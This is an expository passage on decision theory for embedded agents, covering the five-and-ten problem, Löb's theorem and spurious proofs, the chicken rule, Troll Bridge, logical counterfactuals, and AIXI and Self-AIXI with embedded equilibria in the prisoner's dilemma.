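The more general protection is complete uncertainty about one's own actions, but this means setting aside even a good forecast of them. The neighbour's account of the woman is a sound third-person account that includes such a forecast, and she can't choose with it until she removes the forecast. One argument for removing it is that an agent can read any forecast it makes of itself, think further and then act differently, so the forecast has to predict a process with more computing power than the one that produced it. This describes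 Bob, who defies every forecast, better than it describes someone who always eats porridge and knows it. For her, complete uncertainty is a way of setting up the model to answer questions about actions she won't take, even though it doesn't accurately describe what she believes.

### What the translations assume

All of this assumes that one can find the agent in a state of the world. This is easy in the examples because the states consist of the agent's policy, actions and observations, or of ways for the environment to respond to them. But a physicist's description of the room consists of particles. To condition on "she opened the window", one needs a rule for which arrangements of particles count as her opening it, and another for which count as her feeling cooler. Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, discusses later work on such bridge rules and on how an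 agent could learn about a physical world that includes it.

Translating a first-person hypothesis into a third-person model is harder when the agent never observes some parts of the world. Suppose the room turns out cool half the time, whatever she does with the window. In one possible world, a hidden coin fixes the temperature and her action is irrelevant. In another, the coin decides whether an open window cools the room and a shut one warms it, or the reverse. Both worlds give her the same first-person hypothesis, because in each she would see a cool room half the time with either action. But if she opens the window and the room gets cooler, then with the window shut it would still have got cooler in the first world, and would have got warmer in the second. No translation from her first-person hypothesis could recover which world she is in. The method can only return the least informative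 third-person model that fits, which is enough for choosing but not for answering every counterfactual.

In the first-person hypotheses, the agent also lives forever and remembers everything. Its history is an endless series of actions and observations, and its values depend on nothing else. If the woman dies this evening, the series stops, but the third-person account still covers tomorrow. How to translate an account in which the agent dies, forgets or never exists remains an open question. For now, the first-person model cannot represent someone writing a will, because she cares about things she will never observe.

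## What goes wrong when an agent can prove what it will do?

The woman's model gave 0/0 for opening the window when it was certain that she would leave it shut. A computer program can reach this kind of certainty by reading its own source code and working out what the code does. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the difficulties facing agents that must reason about themselves as part of the physical world. The version published by MIRI, the research institute where they worked, illustrates one of these difficulties with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows its own code and wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but it is easy to write a program that reasons correctly and takes the $5.

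### Two programs

The agent is a program, A, and the rest of the world is a program, U. U runs A and pays out whatever A takes. Each program can refer to its own text and the other's by a standard trick called quining. A reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also describe programs, since one can code programs as numbers.

A spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the 5 brings x and taking the 10 brings y, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

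These proofs are about material conditionals. A material conditional "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So if A takes the 5, then "if A takes the 10, it gets 10" and "if A takes the 10, it gets 0" are both true. *Controlling Constant Programs* explains why this is usually harmless. If A could prove both conditionals, it could also prove that it does not take the 10. As long as it can't prove that, it will find only one payoff for each action. Some of its conditionals are true only because their first half is false, but it doesn't know which.

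### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if PA proves that P is true if provable, then PA proves P. This is surprising because one might expect PA to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P, including false ones. In fact it can do so only for claims that it can prove anyway. The proof is short:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". (Kurt Gödel showed how to make sentences refer to themselves like this.)
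2. Suppose L is provable. PA can then also prove *that* L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
3. We are assuming that if P is provable, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. But that is what L states. We have therefore proved L, and P follows from step 3.

### How the agent talks itself out of ten dollars

Now let P be the claim "if A takes the 5, U pays 5, and if A takes the 10, U pays 0".

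1. Suppose P is provable. If A searches for long enough, it will find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A then takes the 5.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true. A does not take the 10, so the second half is also true, because its first clause is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can establish this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds the proof and takes the 5.

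Agent A turns down the 10 because it finds a proof that taking the 10 brings nothing, and the proof's conclusion is true because A turns down the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no mistake, and a longer search only makes A more likely to find the proof.

An engineer reading U can easily see that a program that takes the 10 gets 10, but she does this by imagining a different program in A's place. She has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which MIRI's version of the survey describes as most of the work. A is instead evaluating what happens if A itself takes the 10, even though A is a program that doesn't take it.

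People have no trouble taking the 10. Someone who knows that she will take it may believe something absurd about taking the 5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because she is wrong only about the option she should reject, whereas the program's absurd prediction is about the option it should take.

### How easily does this happen?

The example is slightly contrived, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because A takes the 10 only if it fails to find a proof. Suppose instead that A looks for any proofs about what its actions yield, starting with the shortest. It will quickly prove that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10, and so take the 10.

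But natural proofs are not always the shortest. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program and acts on a proof only after checking that it is valid. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, evaluates an agent's policies from a point before its observations.) The separate program returns only proofs that taking the 5 is best. By the same argument as before, such a proof exists, so the agent checks it and takes the 5.

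This could also happen by accident. Suppose U does a very long calculation before paying out the 10. The natural proof that taking the 10 yields 10 has to include the calculation, but the spurious proof in favour of the 5 can leave it out, so the spurious proof may be much shorter. And if the calculation ended with U paying 0 rather than 10, the agent might correctly take the 5 for the same bad reason.

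*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when such agents fail. The agent has an imaginary device that tells it whether any given claim is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA). For each action, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first for which it can be proved that if the agent takes the action, it gets that payoff. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, this can be proved for every payoff, so the agent records whichever one it checks first. Its choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it checks first for each action.

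Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the 10 dollar bill. For each bill, the agent can first ask about any of the three payoffs, so there are nine combinations of first questions. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, the agent takes the 5 dollar bill in two of them, when it first asks whether the 10 dollar bill brings 0 and starts with a payoff other than 0 for the 5 dollar bill.

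### Acting against one's own proofs

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action.

Assuming PA proves only truths, this never happens, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false by acting on it. The rule still blocks the argument for the 5. If PA proved P, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, since taking the 10 brings 10. The agent would then take the 10 and get 10, so P would be false. The step from "P is provable" to "P is true" therefore no longer works, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

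An agent can have this protection without an explicit rule. The agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* first looks for a proof that some action brings the best possible payoff. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, PA would also prove that the action brings the best payoff, so the agent could end up taking it. The maximal value that infra-Bayesianism gives to ruled-out histories works similarly. Benson-Tilsen proves that searching for the best payoff first is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result to an agent of this kind that knows only its actions and the possible payoffs.

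The drawback is that the agent limits what it can know about itself by making itself unpredictable to its own reasoning, like Bob, who defies every forecast he reads. Benson-Tilsen doubts whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule, and notes that the rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

### Trying things at random

A little uncertainty is not enough to prevent this problem. No program can be sure that its hardware will work, but an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about that case. The cosmic ray problem described earlier also shows that an agent can have a well-defined but useless expectation about an action it would take only if something had damaged it.

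Another remedy is exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with some small probability. If it faces the same choice many times, it will sometimes take the 10 and see that it gets 10. It will also sometimes take the 5, which costs it 5 cents a round on average if it explores in 2 per cent of rounds and is equally likely to pick either action. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the others.

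A more serious problem is that an action can have different results when an agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a policy. In an example from MIRI's version of the survey, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. Stealing once at random might be profitable, since the interviewer may not be able to foresee the theft or may not bother to punish a single one. But nobody would hire an agent that steals whenever stealing is profitable. If the agent learns about stealing from random thefts that were profitable, it will wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing would be profitable too.

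Playing chicken and exploring look quite different, but *Troll Bridge*, a post whose results are due to Sam Eisenstat, connects them by a series of small steps:

- take any action that one has proved one will not take
- take any action to which one gives probability 0
- take any action to which one gives a probability below some small number ε
- take each action at random with probability ε

The first two rules are the same if an agent assigns probability 0 to exactly the claims it can disprove. The ε threshold extends the rule to actions the agent has hardly ever tried, and exploration replaces the threshold with randomness from outside.

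### The troll under the bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows how both remedies can fail. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if PA is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and it can prove that wading brings 0. It then reasons as follows:

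1. Suppose I cross, and suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved something better about crossing, that it brings 10 or 0.
3. PA would then have proved two different payoffs for something that I actually do, so PA would be inconsistent.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing brings −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing brings −10, crossing brings −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

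The agent wades. Wading is defensible, because the agent cannot prove that PA is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But for that reason it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. A program with the single instruction "cross" would get to the other side, because PA is consistent, as practically every mathematician believes.

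When the agent reasons with probabilities, the choice itself is wrong. Suppose the agent crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, wades if it gives wading probability 0, and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Now suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it would cross only because it gave crossing probability 0. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent is again certain that crossing brings −10.

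The agent refuses to cross however small the risk, because the proof makes it certain that there will be an explosion if it crosses. If it instead thought there was a 1 per cent chance that it would be crossing for a dumb reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. If the explosion lowered utility by only a millionth of a unit, crossing would be worth about 9.9. The refusal is disappointing because probabilities help with other difficulties that Löb's theorem causes. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the theorem stops agents from trusting their own later reasoning only if they rely on proofs.

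A similar argument applies to an agent that explores, if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Some learning agents might cross safely for years, collecting 10 each time, until they find the proof and never cross again. A learner that does no logical reasoning can also fail if its early crossings are all random, because it sees the bridge blow up each time. But if it starts out confident enough to cross deliberately, it will keep crossing.

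A commenter thought the agent's reasoning looks sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can prove. The reply was that a chess player can't call a move insane before working out where it leads, and must do so without assuming that whoever plays the move is mad. Otherwise the player might avoid a good move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

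*Troll Bridge* compares this to the smoking lesion. In both cases, the agent avoids an action because taking it would be a sign of an internal defect that would cause both the action and something bad. But in the smoking lesion the correlation is a fact about the population, while at the bridge the agent's own proof creates it.

In the simplest version, the troll never has any cause to act, and the agent loses 10 only because of what it has proved about itself. This counts against dismissing the troll as unfair on the grounds that it punishes an agent's reasons and not its actions, and that no way of reasoning is safe from a world designed to punish it. It is harder to say what to do about the problem, because agents that drop the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs again, and these are much more common than trolls.

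### Probabilities that are not ratios

Demski thinks an agent could escape both problems if its conditional probabilities were basic rather than ratios, which become 0/0 for an action it is sure it won't take. Hájek and others treat conditional probability as the more fundamental notion. With basic conditional probabilities, an agent that is certain it will take the 5 can still have credence 1 that it gets 10, given that it takes the 10. The bridge argument assumes that an agent that has proved crossing brings −10 must also expect −10 conditional on crossing. An agent with basic conditional probabilities can reject that step if it assigns probability 0 to crossing.

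However, primitive conditional probabilities allow the right answer without guaranteeing it, because the agent's other beliefs don't determine what it should expect from an action to which it gives probability 0. If it is sure that it will take the 5, it could coherently expect to get either 10 or nothing from taking the 10, and it would never take the 10 and find out which is right.

### A robot that reads its own code

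The underlying difficulty is what "if I took the 10" means for a program that doesn't take it. In 2020 the researcher Jessica Taylor illustrated it with a robot that learns that its source code is A. The robot believes it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. It would like to keep believing that it could have taken Y, but A is a fixed calculation, so a world in which A returns Y on those observations is as impossible as one in which 2 + 2 = 5.

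Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a theory of such "logical counterfactuals". Taylor argued that they should stop, because reasoning far enough about a contradictory world lets one prove any statement. She offered two other accounts of the robot.

Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it gets, and no fact about what an untaken action would have brought. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what A returns, so as far as it knows, it could take either action. It can work out what follows from "I take X" and from "I take Y", and take the action with the best guaranteed result. If A returns X, any conditional that starts with "I take Y" is then trivially true, because the robot didn't take Y. The robot was right to think both actions were open, but only in the sense that it had not yet done the calculation.

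This is close to the learning account, and it gives "could" a clear meaning, but it makes another agent's choices hard to assess. An engineer who ran A in advance knows that the robot takes X, so every conditional about Y is trivial for her, and she cannot use these conditionals to judge whether X was a good choice. A commenter replied that the engineer knows more and so is more right, but knowing what the robot will do doesn't tell her whether it should do it.

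Nonrealism also has the problem of spurious proofs, since a robot that proves early that it takes X can then prove anything about Y. Taylor accepted that nonrealism probably needs the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem for it.

Demski wanted nonrealists to use conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals. One reason is a puzzle about an agent that plans to do a happy dance if it gets good news. As a material conditional, "If I get good news, I dance" is also true when no good news comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gives good news a probability of 0.5 and thinks it would dance on only a tenth of such occasions. Conditioning on the material conditional then lowers its credence in good news to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, so merely planning to dance would look like bad news. Taylor answered that an agent deciding whether to dance already knows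 that the news is good.

### Would it have had different code?

Taylor had been a nonrealist, but in 2020 she found her other account more convincing. That account starts from the fact that the same code cannot produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, say B, so it would not have seen that its code was A. The robot therefore makes a mistake when it asks what would have happened if it had taken Y *after learning that its code was A*. It should ask what follows from having a policy that leads to Y, including that its code would be different.

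A spurious proof no longer matters on this account, so the robot needs no chicken rule. It may prove that A takes the 5, but it can't infer anything from this about taking the 10, because its code would then not be A. The account also suits problems in which an agent does better by choosing a whole policy in advance, such as the one where a predictor tosses a coin and rewards people who would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

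The drawback is that what the robot has already seen depends on what it is about to do. If its code had been B, its programmers would have written B, so something about them must have been different too. Demski objected that this only moves the contradiction from the robot to the programmers. Taylor replied that the chain of differences must eventually end in different initial conditions, laws or random events, and that none of these is logically impossible.

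Demski's main objection was that such a world may be too different from the actual one to guide the agent's choice. Suppose a robot can go left or right every day. Going left has always brought 10, and going right brings 5. To consider going right, the robot must imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has learned. In a world with such a robot, going right might bring 100. The actual robot would then go right and get 5.

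Taylor thought logical counterfactuals were worse off, because they require the robot to imagine that a perfect maximiser goes right when left is better. The robot would more naturally conclude that it was not a perfect maximiser. Demski then described the trouble this could cause in the long run. For each number N, there is a possible robot whose built-in exception makes it go right after N days if it has gone right at most 1/N of the time. Suppose a tenth of these robots live in worlds with enormous rewards. By about N = 10, one of them looks very lucky. The actual robot could then never learn to go left more than about 90 per cent of the time, because whenever it passed that mark, it would go right in order to turn out to be the lucky robot. It would average at most 9.5 a day instead of 10.

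Demski admitted to guessing at how the robot would reason, since Taylor had not given an exact procedure. But this reasoning has the same fault as that of the evidential smoker, who refrains because smoking would be bad news about her. Taylor herself saw the resemblance to the smoking lesion.

Someone else suggested that B should be as close to A as possible, with the same code except for one exception that makes it return Y here. This would keep the rest of the world nearly unchanged and would probably stop the robot from imagining huge rewards. It also closely resembles deleting the arrows into an action in a causal graph. Taylor accepted it as one way to complete her account, but noted that a troll could punish such crude exceptions. She agreed that her account doesn't specify what B is, which makes no difference in most problems but a large difference in some. She later wrote that policy-dependent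 source code works less well than she had thought.

### Giving up on both kinds of counterfactual

Taylor went further in an August 2025 post that tries to do philosophy with as few assumptions as possible. She rejected causal counterfactuals because they describe worlds in which something breaks the laws of physics, so no observation could show which are true. She also rejected logical counterfactuals, because standard modal logic makes every logical truth necessary.

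This leaves EDT, or else the view that there is in general no fact about which action by a given agent best achieves a goal. Taylor did not endorse EDT because she thought it needs too many extras to work, such as infinitely small probabilities or probabilities conditional on events of probability 0, which Demski's remedy relies on. Instead of advice, she offered the statistical observation that some people succeed in business more often than others, and that their success is correlated with how they make decisions. These are third-person facts, and she did not assume that anyone could turn them into a workable first-person theory of what to do.

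One critic answered that Taylor had conflated three kinds of counterfactual. An alternative might exist elsewhere, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If the world is not deterministic, it might have been possible at the time but never happened. Or it might only be a hypothesis. Engineers planned the moon landing with hypotheses of this kind, applying the actual laws of physics to imaginary starting conditions, so even the events they imagined broke no laws. Taylor agreed that such reasoning is useful and said she doubted only the metaphysics people attach to it.

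Another critic, who also prefers EDT to CDT, pointed out that philosophy is hard and slow, so the failure so far to find a good decision theory is only weak evidence that none exists. Taylor concedes this in the post and invites anyone who disagrees to solve the problem.

The moon landing example is a good reply to the claim that counterfactuals must break the laws of physics, but it helps the robot less. Engineers can freely choose the starting conditions for an imaginary rocket because the rocket isn't doing the planning. To use the same method on its own action, the robot needs starting conditions from which the actual laws lead to its taking Y. In a deterministic world, if its observations stay the same, those are conditions in which somebody built a different robot, and it still has to decide which different robot to imagine.

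## What do agents that learn to predict their own actions choose?

The robot in Taylor's example learned its exact code. An agent that never sees its code can still learn what it tends to do the way it learns about the weather, by keeping a record and looking for patterns. It then has many hypotheses about itself. Different actions fit different hypotheses, so it can suppose without contradiction that it takes any of those actions.

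### AIXI and Self-AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealised learner, in 2000. In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are, roughly, all the environments that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, updates the weights as observations come in, and takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward.

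The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains using a universal computer, one that can run any program. The probability of a string of symbols is the chance that the computer's output starts with that string when its input is a series of coin flips. The flips spell out a given n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. No real computer could run AIXI, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a gold standard for practical programs to aim for.

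AIXI predicts its observations but treats its actions as free inputs. It therefore learns about its environment only from what happens after it acts, not from the fact that it chose a certain action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, another account of AIXI, lists "Actions as random variables" among the topics still to explore.

In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own actions. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. To choose, it considers each possible next action and predicts what it would do afterwards, whereas AIXI works out what it would be best to do then. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), this avoids an exhaustive search through sequences of future actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests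 that this approach also describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

An agent like this can learn to plan well even though it only looks one step ahead. As it learns that it always picks the action that looks best one step ahead, it starts to predict that it will do so next time too. It is then in effect looking two steps ahead, and later three. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI, given certain assumptions, one of which is that its hypotheses about itself include its true policy.

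Self-AIXI uses forecasts of its later actions. Even most people who think that deliberation crowds out prediction would allow this. Self-AIXI also has a credence about its present action, but doesn't use it to choose. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about its environment. So if it plays a game against a copy of itself, its own move gives it no evidence about the copy's move.

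### One hypothesis for the agent and the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two sets of hypotheses with one. Each hypothesis is a "universe", made up of an environment and the agent's policy, so it gives a probability to every sequence of actions and observations. This makes it a third-person hypothesis.

Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action and e what it observes next, including its reward. Let w(λ | h) be the agent's credence in universe λ. Its credence that it will take action a is an average over universes:

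ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

Supposing that it takes a, it revises its credence in each universe:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

It then uses the revised credences to predict what it would observe:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

The agent does this for each action and takes the one with the highest expected reward, including rewards from later steps. This is EDT applied to a sequence of choices. A CDT agent could use the same universes but would skip the middle formula, so it would predict its observations using the credences it had before supposing anything.

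The calculation uses the act credence ρ(a | h) only as a divisor. The evidential and causal predictions can differ only if the action is more probable in some universes than in others, because otherwise supposing the action does not change the probability of any universe.

When every universe is deterministic, each one fixes the agent's next action. When the agent supposes that it will take a given action, it rules out every universe in which it does something else, and it picks the action that leaves the best universes. Meulemans and colleagues say that such agents act "as if their actions decide which universe they live in". The true universe may have been fixed all along, but the agent doesn't know which one it is or what its own policy is, so as far as it knows, it could still take any of several actions. Such an agent is close to a working model of the learning account.

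### Playing against a copy

The two identical reasoners who had to cooperate or defect in separate rooms faced a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the player choosing the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it even against an exact copy. For an agent that conditions on its action, let p be its credence that the other player cooperates if it cooperates, and q its credence that the other player cooperates if it defects. Then

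Cooperate: 2p

Defect: 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Cooperating is better whenever p − q is more than one half. If the agent is certain that the other player is an exact copy that will do the same, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

Suppose the agent is less certain that the other player is a copy, and has credence β that it is. A player that is not a copy cooperates with probability x, whatever the agent does. Then p = β + (1 − β)x and q = (1 − β)x, so p − q = β. With these payoffs, cooperation has the higher expected payoff if the agent thinks it is more likely than not to be playing a copy, regardless of the value of x.

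The agents don't have to start out this confident. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two agents play many rounds, and each cares only about the current round. They are copies, but neither knows this. Each starts with credence α that the other is a copy and credence 1 − α that the other has an unrelated policy. Because they run the same program, they always make the same move, and each match is evidence that they are copies.

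Let m be the initial probability that a policy picked at random would have defected in every round so far. If the players are copies, a history of mutual defection needs only one such policy, so its probability is m. If they are unrelated, it needs two, and its probability is m². By Bayes' rule,

β = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

The table uses invented values of m, with α = 0.2.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | β | Advantage of cooperating, 2β − 1 |
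|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. What persuades them is that they have defected together so often.

They might also defect forever. Suppose a fifth of all policies always defect, so that m never falls below 0.2. If α is 0.15, β can never rise above 0.47, and the agents never cooperate, even though they are copies. In general, they come to cooperate only if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the long-run value. So the outcome depends on a credence the agents had before the game began.

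Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large if the agent prefers simple hypotheses, because a universe with two copies needs one program for both players, while a universe with two unrelated players needs two programs and a description about twice as long. They also prove that Solomonoff's weights always make an agent's policy informative about its environment, with no upper limit on how informative it can be. But the proof uses specially constructed pairs of policies and environments that share a subroutine, so it doesn't show that an agent's credence about any particular opponent would be high enough to make cooperation the better choice.

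### What play settles into

The main theorems assume that the agent's hypotheses contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true universe some positive credence. Its predictions then approach the true probabilities, even if other agents are also learning and changing their behaviour. The total expected error of its predictions, over all time, is at most the negative logarithm of its initial credence in the true universe. For an initial credence of one in a thousand, this bound is about 10 bits.

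In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy is the best response to the others' actual policies, held fixed. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player whose opponent cooperates gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* by two different conditions:

- Each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, when it conditions on its actions.
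- Those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens.

Suppose both agents cooperate, and each believes that if it defected, the other would too. Each expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Each also correctly expects the other to cooperate. Since neither ever defects, nothing contradicts their beliefs about what would happen if they did. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of this kind.

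Agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if they see all the moves, know their own payoffs and give every action some probability. If they all have the same beliefs, they approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the players share one account of how their policies depend on each other. If each agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the others, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved this last result for ordinary Bayesian agents in 1993.

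The new equilibria are partly based on Spohn's dependency equilibria, in which players' actions can be probabilistically dependent and each player evaluates an action by conditioning on it. Meulemans and colleagues combine this with Kalai and Lehrer's idea that players can have different beliefs as long as what happens doesn't contradict those beliefs. Spohn argues that dependency equilibria are rational, not just a description of what people do. But he relies on a "reflexive" decision theory that allows causal links between the players' decision processes, whereas Meulemans and colleagues' agents need only treat their own moves as evidence.

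Aumann's correlated equilibrium doesn't allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' moves are correlated because each player receives a private message from a common source. But a player who considers ignoring its message doesn't expect that to change the other player's move.

### Can the true universe be among the hypotheses?

It is hard to give an agent a grain of truth, because the true universe includes the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its hypotheses and initial credences. AIXI, for example, considers every environment that a program could simulate. No program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so AIXI's hypotheses do not include an environment that contains another AIXI.

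Adding the missing hypothesis by hand doesn't help. Suppose Ann's hypotheses about Ben leave out his actual policy, and she adds it. Her best policy may then change, so Ben has to add her new policy to his hypotheses, which may change his best policy, and so on. Cole Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI has the same difficulty. This agent predicts its actions and observations together using Solomonoff's weights. Its own behaviour is not among its hypotheses, and it fails to learn some sequences of actions and observations.

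The solution uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number. The program that the query is about can also query the oracle.

This can lead to the kind of paradox that Bob posed for the prediction machine. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer is then wrong. The oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random. The oracle never has to state the probability of one half, which Bob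 would falsify if he were told it.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. Meulemans and colleagues use one to construct a set of universes that includes every computable universe, as well as universes containing agents that reason about the whole set. An agent can then predict another agent that is predicting it, without an endless regress. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI.

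Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. It is closer to Solomonoff's theory because it doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never stop. But it requires all the agents to have the same initial credences and to look only a limited number of steps ahead. With either oracle, every agent has to consult the same one, whose answers are already consistent with one another. The theorems therefore don't explain how agents could reach consistent predictions of each other from scratch.

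### Actions that the agent is sure it won't take

The formulas divide by ρ(a | h), so they fail for an action with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require every action to have some positive probability, and point out that including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random guarantees this. The formulas then give a result, but it can be misleading, as in the cosmic ray problem.

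Suppose an agent gives credence 0.999 to a universe in which it and its copy both certainly defect, and 0.001 to one in which both act at random. If it supposes that it cooperates, only the random universe is possible. The other player cooperates half the time there, so cooperating is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. If it supposes that it defects, it remains almost certain that it is in the first universe, and defecting is worth about 1.0005. The agent therefore defects, even though it is nearly certain that it is playing a copy. Its estimate of the value of cooperating comes entirely from the universe in which the players are not alike.

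In the exact equilibria, some actions have probability zero. The value of such an action is the limit of its values in a series of models that give it smaller and smaller probabilities, but different series can have different limits. Suppose mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε, and ε shrinks towards 0. If the remaining ε is on mutual defection, defecting is worth 1. If it is on the agent defecting while the other cooperates, defecting is worth 3. In both cases the agents end up certain of mutual cooperation, but cooperating is the best response only in the first. Someone has to choose the series, and that choice settles the counterfactual question that the theory was meant to answer.

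In an embedded equilibrium, an agent that considers an action it never takes in the true universe infers that it must be in a different universe, much as Taylor's robot inferred that its code would have been different. Taylor didn't specify which code that would be. For the embedded equilibrium, an external rule about how the players' policies can depend on each other determines which universe the agent infers, but the designer or nature has to supply that rule.

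The problem is more serious when agents must also learn what their rewards are. An agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never try one and find out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may be especially prone to this problem, since it can take deviating as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

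Self-AIXI has the same weakness. Catt and colleagues needed a technical assumption for their proof, and conjectured that it holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this conjecture with an environment in which an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to act as well as its own beliefs allow, even though its hypotheses contain a grain of truth. Agents that look further ahead over time avoid this problem. Agents can also explore to correct false beliefs, but an agent that explores at random might destroy itself.

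### Does self-prediction lead to EDT?

An agent can predict its own actions perfectly well and still defect against its copy. Self-AIXI defects if its hypotheses about the other player rule out causal influence between simultaneous moves. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an agent whose beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment behaves just like an agent with separate hypotheses about the two. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* also notes that one way of defining the values of Self-AIXI's actions would make it a one-step causal decision theorist.

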